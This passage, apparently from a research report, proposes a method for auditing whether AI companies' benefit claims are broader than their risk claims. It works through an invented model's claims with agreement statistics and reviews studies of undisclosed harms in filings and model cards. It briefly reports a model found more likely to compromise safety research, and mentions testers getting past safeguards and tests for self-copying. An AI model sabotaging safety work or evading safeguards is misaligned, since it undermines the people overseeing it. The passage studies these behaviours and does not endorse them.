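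OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), which covers a life sciences model, goes further by including a chapter called "Beneficial Capability Evaluations", with sections on medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research. A later chapter covers biological and chemical risk under eight headings, from laboratory troubleshooting to a screen for how coronaviruses enter cells. This is close to the fix suggested for the invented medical research announcement, which was to put a drug-chemistry score beside a weapons score. Both chapters report what the same model can do in the same field, rather than outcomes such as cured patients or finished weapons.

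Putting the benefit and risk chapters in one document does not settle whether the benefits or the risks are larger, and a strong result can belong in both chapters. One test that OpenAI lists under biological risk involves AAV, a virus that doctors use to carry genes into patients. The ability to predict which versions of the virus's shell will work could also help a gene therapist. The shared document at least lets a biologist see that overlap and question how OpenAI classified the test.

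Meta proposes a more direct comparison for models that reach its operational threshold for dual-use cyber skills. It says it will study how much the capability helps attackers and defenders, given each side's actual money, motivation and skill. The study would compare benefit and harm at the level of use, for the same software and presumably over the same period. This would be harder than comparing two benchmark scores, because defenders have to patch every vulnerable machine to keep out an attacker who needs only one.

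## How to audit a document for mismatched scope

A critic can nearly always find two sentences with mismatched scope, such as a forecast of cured diseases and the result of a weapons test. A defender can answer with a pair that match, such as OpenAI's claims about Astra's cybersecurity skill. Both sets of quotations may be accurate, but neither shows how common mismatches are. Critics and defenders therefore still dispute whether the mismatch can be measured or only illustrated with chosen quotations, as well as whether it misleads.

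Scope mismatch looks partly measurable. *Whose Risks Count?* reports that two coders who sorted AI harms by level (capability, human interaction or systemic effects) agreed well beyond chance. But the study coded only harms. Although it contrasts the benefits that companies claim for society with the risks they report to investors, its only example of a benefit claim is a commitment in Alphabet's AI principles. To measure the mismatch, an auditor would have to code benefit claims and risk claims by the same rules.

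### The procedure

An audit could have eight steps:

1. Fix the set of documents before extracting any claims. One workable rule is to take everything the company published about the model from a month before launch to a month after, plus any document that those pages cite as a reason for release. Save copies, because companies edit their pages. OpenAI changed the topic label on its essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" after publication, as Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo found in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026).
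2. Extract every claim that the model or the company does good or harm, or will do so. Decide beforehand how to split long sentences, since a promise of cures, cheaper energy and better schools could count as one claim or three. Include footnotes, because OpenAI explains in one how severe a harm must be.
3. Mark the claims that support a decision. The best evidence is a passage in which the company announces a decision and gives its reasons.
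4. Code each claim on the six dimensions of scope, using a codebook written before the coding starts. Coders should quote the words that justify each code.
5. Have two people code every claim without seeing each other's work, and calculate their agreement on each dimension before they discuss it.
6. Compare the distribution of codes for benefits with the distribution for risks.
7. Search the documents for a stated reason for each difference.
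8. Send the results to the company, and publish its reply with any codes that change.

Step 3 takes the most judgement. Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* and gives an example from the GPT-4 system card, where OpenAI wrote that it had balanced minimising risk, enabling positive uses and learning from deployment. Positive uses were therefore part of the stated reasoning, so an auditor should mark the claims about them as premises. Most documents are less explicit about their reasoning.

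Two more of Samadi's examples affect how claims should be coded. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model gives one level of chemical and biological risk before safeguards and a lower level after them. These are separate claims, and only the lower level supports Meta's decision to deploy. OpenAI warned in the card for its o1 model that its tests gave a lower bound on the risk, because better prompts or tools could reveal more ability. A coder who records "measured score" without that warning makes the evidence look stronger than OpenAI did.

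### An invented example

Suppose an invented company launches an invented model called Heron, with an announcement and a system card. The announcement contains this sentence:

> We are releasing Heron because what it will do for health care, schools and small firms justifies the risks that remain after our safeguards.

An auditor extracts 20 claims from the two documents, and two coders decide whether each concerns the model, its use or society. A claim is a premise if the release sentence relies on it. The premises are therefore the claims about benefits in the three named fields and about the five remaining risks listed in the card's summary.

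| Side | Claim | First coder | Second coder | Premise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Heron will bring the power of intelligence to all humanity | Society | Society | No |
| Benefit | It scores 91 per cent on a medicinal chemistry test | Model | Model | Yes |
| Benefit | In a trial, it helped pharmacists spot dangerous drug combinations faster | Use | Use | Yes |
| Benefit | Health care will cost everyone less | Society | Society | Yes |
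| Benefit | The economy will grow faster | Society | Society | No |
| Benefit | It makes fewer coding errors than our last model | Model | Model | No |
| Benefit | Small firms will get legal help that only large firms could afford | Society | Use | Yes |
| Benefit | Pupils in a pilot learned a term's algebra in six weeks | Use | Use | Yes |
| Benefit | Poor countries will catch up with rich ones | Society | Society | No |
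| Benefit | Public services will improve | Society | Society | No |
| Risk | It knows no more about making known biological weapons than a novice with a search engine | Model | Model | Yes |
| Risk | It failed to break into a simulated company network | Model | Model | Yes |
| Risk | It refused 99 per cent of test requests for help with weapons | Model | Model | Yes |
| Risk | Hired testers needed 40 hours to get past its safeguards | Use | Model | Yes |
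| Risk | It did not try to copy itself during tests | Model | Model | Yes |
| Risk | Some users may come to depend on it emotionally | Use | Use | No |
| Risk | It answers 2 per cent of medical test questions wrongly | Model | Model | No |
| Risk | Fraudsters may use it to deceive large numbers of people | Use | Society | No |
| Risk | The public may find it harder to tell which news is true | Society | Society | No |
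| Risk | Users may type in secrets that other people later see | Use | Use | No |

The first coder puts six of the ten benefits but only one of the ten risks at the level of society, a gap of 50 percentage points. The second coder puts five benefits and two risks there, a gap of 30 points.

The coders agree on 17 of the 20 claims, or 85 per cent, but they would have agreed on some of these by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

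κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first coder used "model", "use" and "society" 7, 6 and 7 times, and the second used them 8, 5 and 7 times. If both had assigned those codes at random, they would have matched on (7×8 + 6×5 + 7×7) / (20×20) of the claims, or 33.75 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.3375) / (1 − 0.3375), or about 0.77. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

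Researchers usually call a kappa of 0.77 substantial agreement, yet the two coders' gaps differ by 20 points. Kappa counts all disagreements between codes equally, but only some change the gap. The disagreement over the 40 hours of testing has no effect on it, because neither coder chose "society". The disagreements over legal help and fraud both reduce the second coder's gap. An auditor should therefore publish each coder's gap as well as kappa.

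The coders then discuss the three claims. They code the 40 hours as "use" because Weidinger and colleagues treat the effort a tester needs as evidence about human interaction. They also code the fraud claim as "use" because it describes many separate victims and does not mention banks or public trust. They cannot decide how to code the sentence about legal help, which could describe either what some customers will do with Heron or a change in who can use the law across a whole economy.

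| Claims counted | Reading of the legal help sentence | Benefits at society level | Risks at society level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | Society | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| All 20 | Use | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 10 premises | Society | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| 10 premises | Use | 20% | 0% | 20 points |

One ambiguous sentence changes the gap by a fifth when the auditor counts everything, and halves it when the auditor counts only premises. It also affects the agreement score, since kappa would have been 0.85 if the second coder had originally chosen "society" for that sentence. The auditor should publish both readings and ask the company which one it meant.

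An auditor can also check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. *Whose Risks Count?* uses a similar check, shuffling the types of harm among each company's incidents 1,000 times. In the Heron example, randomly assigning the first coder's seven "society" codes to the 20 claims would produce a gap of 50 points or more, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time. Randomly assigning two such codes to the ten premises would produce a 40-point gap 44 per cent of the time.

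The release sentence still makes an unsound comparison between cheaper health care for everyone and five narrow test results, whatever the shuffling shows. But one document is very weak evidence of a company's habits. If the premises in four such documents followed the same pattern, with 8 of 20 benefits and none of 20 risks at the level of society, chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.3 per cent of the time. That figure is somewhat too low, because companies reuse sentences from one launch to the next, so the claims are not independent.

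Heron looks better on another of the six dimensions than it does on level. Three of its five benefit premises rest on tests or trials, as do all five risk premises. The company has therefore tested many of the benefits it relies on and does not support them only with forecasts.

### Reasons and replies

The company may have a good reason for a gap, so a gap alone does not show a fault. Suppose Heron's card includes two explanations. The first is that the company did not assess jobs or prices because these depend on employers and governments. The second is that it tested knowledge of weapons with written questions because a realistic trial would mean helping people make a weapon.

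The auditor should apply each reason to the benefits too. The first reason would also exclude the promise of cheaper health care, so it does not justify the difference. The second applies only to weapons and explains why the company ran a trial with pharmacists but not with would-be attackers, so the auditor should record that difference as justified.

The company's reply can change an audit's result considerably. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) sent draft scores to the companies they assessed in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and the scores rose by an average of 9.71 points out of 100 after the companies responded. An auditor who doesn't ask for a reply could easily blame a company for omitting something it had published elsewhere.

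Replies also let companies improve their position after the fact. That suits an index meant to encourage disclosure, but an audit of a release decision concerns the reasons the company gave at the time. The auditor should change the codes if Heron's developer points to a page the auditor missed, but if the developer publishes a new page about employment the following week, the auditor should mention it and leave the codes alone. The company might also reply that the release sentence was advertising and that its safety committee considered only the five risks. If it can show this, the decision did not involve a scope shift, though the company should still correct the sentence.

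### What existing methods offer

Only one of the published methods closest to this task scores benefits separately. Wan and colleagues rate 13 companies on 100 indicators, one of which is whether the company has disclosed an assessment of the benefits of deploying its model. By that definition, a company could earn the point with a study of one hospital or a forecast for the whole world. Five other indicators cover risks, but none compares the scope of the risks with that of the benefits.

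The index is more useful as a model of procedure. Two team members independently scored all 1,300 pairs of company and indicator, disagreed on 138, and settled the differences. Their raw agreement was 89.4 per cent. If both awarded about 40 per cent of the points, which is close to the final average, chance alone would produce 52 per cent agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be roughly 0.78. The team also used AI agents to find information, but people reviewed everything the agents retrieved.

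An auditor can check whether a document justifies leaving out a risk, as Stelling and colleagues did when they scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. On this criterion, OpenAI scored 50 per cent, Anthropic 25 and Meta 10. Neither OpenAI nor Meta explained why the risks it excluded had failed its tests for inclusion. Cohere scored only 10 per cent, although it did give a reason for rejecting radiological and nuclear risks, which was that research on them was methodologically immature. An auditor of scope would also need to compare risks with benefits, by asking whether research on the benefits is any more mature.

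The criterion closest to benefits is whether a company that accepts more risk than industries such as aviation justifies this, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. All 12 companies scored zero. The scores predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which introduced the risk-benefit determination, so Anthropic's score might now be higher. One researcher scored each criterion first and two others reviewed the results, repeating this until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but it also makes the process less suitable for measuring agreement, because the reviewers had seen the first score and so were not independent coders.

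Counting words is much faster than coding claims, but it is a poor substitute, because a company can promise to cure cancer without using the word "benefit", and a sentence about improved safety can advertise a product. Wilfley and colleagues tracked 75 concepts in 424 articles from OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025. "Safety" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024 and "risk" 386 times, while "benefitting humanity" never appeared more than 18 times in any year. These counts don't establish that OpenAI wrote far more about risks than about benefits.

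Words also change their meaning. Wilfley and colleagues found that "policy" was frequent in 2017 and 2018 because it is a technical term in reinforcement learning for a rule for choosing actions. It mostly referred to governance only later. They caught problems like this by reading manually, and released their code so that others could repeat the count. The method works well for studying OpenAI's vocabulary, which was their purpose.

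An auditor can take a standard of evidence from *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers. *Validating Claims About AI* recommends three steps: identify what the claim is about, state the claim exactly, and ask whether the evidence supports it. It applies these steps to GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts with doctorates score about 65 per cent. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those sciences. Claims about specialised science in general need further evidence, such as open-ended questions and tests in medicine or engineering. A high score gives very little support to the claim that the model can reason like a graduate in any field.

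The same steps work for both of Heron's test scores. A score of 91 per cent in medicinal chemistry supports a claim about answering chemistry questions, but not about discovering drugs. A low score on weapons questions supports a claim about the model's knowledge, but does not show what a determined group could achieve by using the model. Salaudeen and colleagues say their method can be applied to claims about risks and effects on society, though their guide covers only capabilities and does not compare benefits with risks.

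*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) comes closest to a ready-made form for auditors. It is one person's proposal on a personal website, so it carries less authority than the work of a research team. Auditors rate a claim from 0 to 4 in each of eight categories, multiply each rating by a weight and divide by four. Safeguards and remaining risk have the largest weight, 18 out of 100, so a rating of 2 there earns 9 points. A separate label records how much confidence the public evidence deserves, because a company can describe its reasoning clearly while keeping the tests secret.

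None of the eight categories or nine types of claim that Samadi distinguishes concerns benefits. A company can also score well on the form by stating its scope precisely, however narrow it is. Heron's weapons claim could get full marks for scope even if the company weighed it against a broader benefit, such as cheaper health care for everyone. An auditor could fix this by filling in the form for benefit claims too and comparing the two sets of answers.

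Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a 2026 review by the Norwegian research institute. Reviewers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. They also found worrying results beneath a reassuring headline, including a test by a British government institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Simula examined the evidence for some capabilities that a company might present as benefits, but its account of the review mentions no score for benefit claims or their scope. Auditors could usefully compare headlines with detailed findings in the same way, since a limit on a claim may appear only in the detail.

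### Common errors

Auditors can most easily exaggerate a mismatch by counting slogans as reasons for a decision. Four of Heron's society-level benefits, including intelligence for all humanity and better public services, do not appear in the release sentence. Samadi asks what decision follows from each safety claim, and an auditor can similarly ask whether the company's stated case for release would be weaker if a benefit claim were false. The stated case for releasing Heron would be no weaker without the promise about public services. Dismissing a sentence because it sounds like advertising is the opposite error. If the company had written that it was releasing Heron because intelligence would benefit all humanity, that slogan would be one of its stated reasons for release.

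Coders can also mistake severity for breadth. Heron's two weapons claims are about how a model answered test questions, but a coder might put them at the level of society because a biological weapon could kill people in every country. That mistake would raise the share of society-level risks from 10 to 30 per cent and cut the gap from 50 points to 30. The codebook should require coders to base the level on what the company examined and to record the number of people in danger separately, under the dimension for people affected.

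An auditor who ignores linked documents may find a mismatch that doesn't exist. According to Samadi, Google DeepMind spread its public case for Gemini 3 Pro over a short model card, a longer report on severe risks and a supplement on methods. Someone who read only the card would learn that the model had reached none of the company's critical thresholds, but would miss how those thresholds were defined and the reasoning. In the Heron example, suppose the card's summary also relied on a separate report that assessed four society-level risks. Four of the nine risk premises (44 per cent) would then concern society, compared with 40 per cent of the benefit premises.

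The right set of documents depends on what the auditor wants to know. Stelling and colleagues left out system cards because they were studying lasting commitments, and because including the cards could have unfairly favored companies that publish more. But in an audit of a launch decision, leaving out the system card would remove most of the risk evidence.

Language models can code thousands of claims cheaply, but relying on a single model is risky. *Whose Risks Count?* used two, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. Over three runs, the kappa between them was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but only 0.73 to 0.80 for level, which suggests that level is harder to judge. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may make the same mistakes. To check for this, a human coder labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages from company filings, and reached kappas of 0.92 and 0.89 with Opus.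 These figures combine several labels, so they do not show how well the human and the model agreed on level alone.

A language model used to code a company's documents may be that company's own product. Whether this biases the results is unknown, but an auditor can guard against it by using models from two developers and having a person code a sample. The auditor should calculate agreement separately for benefits and risks. A model might code vague promises as claims about society but equally vague warnings as claims about users, and this might not show up in an overall kappa.

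A final error is to count every test as a separate claim. If Heron's developer added ten more weapons tests to its card, society-level risks would fall from one in ten to one in twenty and the gap would grow from 50 points to 55, so the company would look worse for doing more safety work. To avoid this, an auditor can group all the claims about one harm before counting, so that a dozen tests on biological weapons count once. Benefit claims need the same grouping, or a company could hide its broad promises among dozens of benchmark scores.

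## Which harms company disclosures leave out

An audit like Heron's can show that one company left social harms out of its disclosures for one launch, but not whether those harms happen or whether companies in general leave out the same ones. A longer checklist would probably fix scattered gaps, but if companies keep leaving out one kind of harm, the cause is probably something about how they choose risks.

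Most of the evidence on this question comes from outside safety frameworks, mainly from listed companies' investor filings and the model cards that developers post with the models they share.

### Harm to investors and harm to everyone else

*Whose Risks Count?* uses company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Registered companies must describe their "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. They can face legal liability for misleading statements.

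This standard is called financial materiality. Its defenders expect harms to other people to affect investors eventually, through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Under another standard, impact materiality, a company reports harms to the people its activities affect, even if those harms never cost it anything. Double materiality requires companies to apply both standards.

An event can be material under one standard but not the other. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, which threatened their revenue and press freedom. Alphabet, Google's parent company, named no risk of that type in its filings before or after. In the same month, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings did cover that type of risk. Under impact materiality, Alphabet would have had to consider the harm to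 the news outlets, whether or not it expected to lose money as a result.

*Whose Risks Count?* repeats this comparison on a large scale. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Two language models labelled the incidents and the filings' passages about AI with 24 risk types from an MIT repository. For each incident, the researchers looked for its risk type in the company's filings at the time and in the next periodic filing.

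Only 1,901 incidents had suitable company filings from both before and after the incident. Another 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC, and the remaining 329 lacked a suitable filing from before or after. Of the 1,901, companies disclosed the risk type both before and after the incident in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99 and only beforehand in seven. In the other 950, or 50 per cent, they never disclosed it.

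### Three harms that companies almost never disclose

Companies leave out some kinds of harm much more often than others. They disclosed the risk type for 67 per cent of what the researchers call system failures, in which an AI system breaks down, gives false information or has a security weakness, but for only 2 per cent of "social system harms". Across the three categories in that second group, companies missed all 65 incidents of harm to the information ecosystem (the wider supply of news and knowledge), 62 of 64 incidents of disinformation and surveillance, and 38 of 40 in which AI concentrated power.

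The gap appears within individual companies, so it does not arise simply because less forthcoming companies cause more of the social harms. Alphabet had warned of the relevant risk type before 66 per cent of its own system failures and Microsoft before 60 per cent, but neither had done so before any of its social system harms. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, chance alone produced advance disclosure for 29 per cent of social system harms, compared with the actual figure of 1 per cent.

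As companies disclosed more, the share of all incidents they missed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But they have still missed 96 per cent of social system harms since 2024.

This strongly supports the claim that disclosures leave out one kind of harm. But "social system harms" is a narrower category than its name suggests. It excludes job losses and bias, two of the critics' favourite examples, so the 2 per cent figure is not evidence about either. Companies missed between 55 and 64 per cent of incidents in the separate employment category, and 42 per cent of fraud incidents. They have also become much better at disclosing some social harms. Before 2024 they missed 85 per cent of incidents in which discriminatory or toxic content harmed a group, but they have missed only two of 62 since.

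Companies missed 60 per cent of incidents that arose at the level of society and 44 per cent at the level of the system's capabilities, but the three neglected types of harm account for nearly all of that difference. Without them, the study's counts imply that companies missed about 42 per cent of society-level incidents and about 46 per cent of the rest. An auditor who codes only the level of each claim could therefore overlook the pattern, and should also record the type of harm.

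### How much depends on the categories

Matching by risk type is fairly generous to companies. In a check of 94 incidents that companies had covered, two language models each judged that the matching passage described the harm in 89, but almost half of those matches relied on a general statement. For example, the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of the harm when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began making things up.

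The researchers also tried two even looser criteria. They first counted a harm as disclosed if the company had named any risk in the same broad domain, of which there were seven, and then if it had named any AI harm at all.

| What counts as disclosure | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same risk type (24 types) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
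| The same broad domain (7 domains) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Companies miss social system harms more often in every row, whichever categories are used, but the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then to 13 as the categories change.

The researchers prefer the narrow categories because the broad ones combine very different harms. One domain includes both wrong answers from chatbots and damage to the information ecosystem, so a company that had warned only about wrong answers would also get credit for disclosing the risk that a country's independent press could collapse. This is a good reason to distrust the 58 per cent figure, but it also means that anyone who cites the 98 per cent figure should explain how finely the researchers divided the risks.

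### Who can make a company pay

*Whose Risks Count?* suggests that companies disclose a harm when somebody can hold them accountable for it. A person who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, seek compensation or stop using the product. A decline in the quality of public information harms everyone, but hardly anyone can bring a legal claim over it.

This explanation fits the three neglected harms well, but it fits fraud less well. Fraud has obvious victims, yet companies had not disclosed the relevant type of risk in 42 per cent of fraud incidents. In most of these, someone outside the company had misused the AI system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and the law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Company size also matters. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk at the time of only 8 of its 150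 incidents, and Apple at the time of 12 of its 72, perhaps because no single incident was large enough to matter to their investors. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what each incident cost, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or was expensive and went unreported.

Companies sometimes disclose a type of risk without acknowledging that it could harm other people. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose type companies disclosed at some point, the relevant passages named only the company as the victim, through fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation.

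The study's one example of a benefit claim comes from Alphabet's AI principles. Alphabet committed to AI that would "be socially beneficial", and said it would proceed only where the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. The researchers contrast such claims, in which companies present the benefits as shared with society, with filings that record the risks to investors.

This contrast isn't necessarily a scope shift. Alphabet writes its principles for the public and its filings for shareholders, so there is little reason to expect the same list of harms in both. To apply its own rule about benefits and risks, Alphabet would need to assess harms to society, but it could do that outside its stock market filings. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, has a threshold for harmful manipulation. There would be a mismatch if Alphabet relied on the harms listed in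 its filings to judge whether the benefits were large enough.

The sample also represents frontier AI poorly. It excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was registered with the SEC, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76 per cent of the matched incidents, including Tesla, whose incidents often involve driver-assistance software. The databases also depend on news coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries.

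### Jobs and the environment in annual reports

Counting incidents is a poor way to find slow harms, since a firm that gradually stops hiring may never make the news. Another approach is to read what companies write about AI and note which subjects they never mention.

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual SEC filings from over 7,000 companies for 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 to 43 per cent. The researchers then closely read the 2024 filings of 50 companies: the ten largest listed American technology firms, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 more that had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business.

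The 50 companies' filings averaged 11 sentences about legal risks from AI, eight about competition and five about risks to society, though a sentence could count towards more than one category. The risks to society were mostly cyberattacks, fraud, privacy breaches and technical weaknesses. None of the companies mentioned AI's environmental harms, job losses from AI, or the pollution of public information by AI-generated content. The largest technology firms also tended to attribute risks to other people's misuse or faulty data, and seldom acknowledged their own part in building the systems.

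These omissions closely match the critics' list, but the companies also left out dangerous AI capabilities, which safety frameworks are largely about. A subject's absence from an investor filing is therefore very weak evidence about whether the same company covers it in a safety framework.

The two studies of SEC filings differ somewhat on jobs. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no mention of displaced workers, while *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies had disclosed the risk type for more than a third of employment incidents. This is probably because the studies define the risk differently. The employment category in *Whose Risks Count?* also covers inequality and declining job quality, and a passing reference, such as Microsoft's 2018 remark about employment, is enough for a match.

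Newer British evidence suggests that companies are starting to disclose AI's risks to jobs. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify AI passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of reports that mentioned AI's effects on the workforce as a risk rose from 0.3 to 8.5 per cent. The share that mentioned environmental risks rose from zero to 2.9 per cent, and the share that mentioned misinformation and deepfakes rose from 0.1 to 10.4 per cent.

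These figures are rough because the model and the single human annotator often chose different risk categories for the same passage. Most disclosures also contained little detail. In 2025, 41.2 per cent of reports mentioned some AI risk, but Jaworski and Sutton rated the risk disclosure as substantive in only 4.3 per cent. To earn that rating, a company had to explain how the harm would come about and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A count of topics would therefore show an improvement if a company added jobs to its list of risks, even if it had not assessed that risk.

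### What developers write about their models

Model cards resemble safety documents more than investor filings do, because developers write them about particular models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were empty templates or pointers to other cards. The researchers used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the remaining sections, then removed duplicates, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

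They then compared all the mentions, duplicates included, with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports.

| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Misuse by malicious actors | 4% | 22% |
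| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 2% |

The figures partly support both sides. Developers neglected social and economic harms, as critics would predict, but the largest shortfall was in misuse, especially fraud and manipulation. They mentioned bias, a social harm by ordinary definitions, more than any other subject.

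Social, economic and environmental harms make up only 4 per cent of the last column, which reflects what journalists reported. Rao and colleagues warn against reading that figure as these harms' share of the problem, because such harms develop slowly, are difficult to trace to a cause and seldom make the news. The same category made up 18 per cent of the 967 risks they examined from earlier research. That figure reflects what academics thought worth listing, so it doesn't measure how much harm occurs either.

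These cards are also weak evidence about frontier companies. Anyone can post a model on Hugging Face, and many cards come from small developers who adapted someone else's model and copied its risk section. GPT, Claude and Gemini system cards are mostly published elsewhere, and the data end in July 2024.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) studied frontier companies' technical reports, system cards and similar documents on seven series of models released between 2022 and 2025, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They searched for keywords on topics such as toxicity, cyberattack, weapons, factual accuracy, deskilling and addiction, and checked by hand that each word had the relevant meaning. Companies wrote about discrimination and harmful content from the start, and gave increasing attention to cyberattack and weapons in the last two years. They seldom discussed addiction to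 chatbots or deskilling, in which people lose abilities because AI does the work.

Academic researchers also paid little attention to threats to cognition and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten papers on these threats among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. They suggest several causes, including legal requirements, commercial incentives and the difficulty of detecting a harm that builds up over many conversations, but they describe these explanations as largely their own view.

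Some evidence suggests that these two harms are real. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe an experiment by Emma Wiles and colleagues with almost 1,000 management consultants who were learning data science. Those with an AI assistant did better on the tasks but were less able to answer technical questions about the skills involved. That trial could support both a productivity claim and a deskilling claim about the same people, measured against the same comparison group. In another study, which OpenAI helped to run, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, however, and much of the other research relies on one-off surveys in which people describe their own behaviour.

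The keyword search has limits too. Chalkidis and Søgaard counted any discussion, test or intention to reduce a risk as attention to it, so one sentence could be enough for a topic to count as addressed. They chose to leave out economic and environmental harms, so we cannot tell from their results whether companies neglect job losses. Their findings are also becoming outdated. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests for emotional reliance among users under 18, so at least one company now gives the subject some attention.

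### No direct comparison of benefits and risks

No published study appears to compare the scope of benefit claims with that of risk claims in frontier safety documents, though several come close in some respects.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside evaluators. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them, which is consistent with companies disclosing what might cost them money. But the study excluded effects on society as a whole, such as inequality,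 because these depend on how people use a model. It also excluded evaluations of biosecurity and similar dangers. The results therefore cannot show whether developers neglect society-level harms in favour of catastrophic ones.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) describes the range of risks in companies' evaluations as narrow but does not compare it with the range of benefits. Avila's master's dissertation examines how OpenAI presents AI both as a solution to humanity's greatest challenges and as a possible catastrophe. However, it covers OpenAI's public communication, and it is a critical reading rather than a count of claims. De and colleagues also interpreted companies' language about safety, but did not measure the scope of the companies' benefit claims.

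The closest thing to a count of both benefit and risk claims comes from the American annual filings, and it does not support the critics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 43 per cent of companies mentioned AI among their risks in 2024, while only about a quarter mentioned it in the section describing their business. The count shows how often companies mentioned AI, not how broadly they described its effects, and a sentence about using AI in a product is not a claim that society will benefit. The 26 per cent of companies that mentioned AI among their risks but not in the business section probably made no benefit claim to compare.

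## Whether benefits and risks should have the same scope

A company that weighs benefits to all of society against a few technical risks can correct the mismatch by assessing more risks, claiming fewer benefits, or no longer using benefits as a reason for release. Each option has drawbacks, and the best choice depends on the decision the company is trying to justify. Matching the scopes still does not settle how much each benefit and harm should count.

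### Three repairs and their costs

The developer of Heron, an invented model, released it because its effects on health care, schools and small firms justified the remaining risks. To give its risk assessment the same scope, the developer would add what could go wrong in those three fields, such as missed diagnoses, pupils who never learn to write an essay, and layoffs at small law firms. Rough estimates would be enough, as they are for the promised health care savings.

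The difficulty is adding everything up. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that AI can cause financial loss, physical injury, erosion of trust and violations of rights, which may have no common measure. They also find it unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Without an agreed method for adding up a long list, Heron's developer could choose a method that favours release.

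Narrowing the benefits is easier. The developer could drop its claim of cheaper health care for everyone and cite only its trial, in which pharmacists spotted dangerous drug combinations faster. The same trial could record how often pharmacists accepted Heron's mistakes. But this approach leaves out benefits that may be real and large because nobody can demonstrate them yet. It also works only if the company narrows the release as well. If Heron is on sale to everyone, fraudsters can buy it too, and a benefit to pharmacists alone is too narrow to weigh against that risk.

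Some industries come close to the third repair, which removes benefits from the decision. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation rules, which limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to 1 in a billion per flight hour, regardless of how useful the flight is. Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

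Benefits still influence such limits indirectly. Whoever chose one in a billion had already decided that flying was worth some deaths, since a regulator that cared only about safety would ground every aircraft. Between the two British figures, operators must reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", a test that takes cost into account. A fixed limit is also the same for a model that could help cure a disease as for one that writes better advertisements. AI companies mostly set their own limits, whereas the US aviation regulator sets the limit for airlines.

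When a company is deciding whether safeguards are strong enough, the best fix is probably to remove the benefit claims. When it is launching a product with one main use, it can narrow its benefit claims to that use. If it wants to argue that its work is good for society, only widening the range of risks it considers would support that conclusion.

### The baseline can reverse the result

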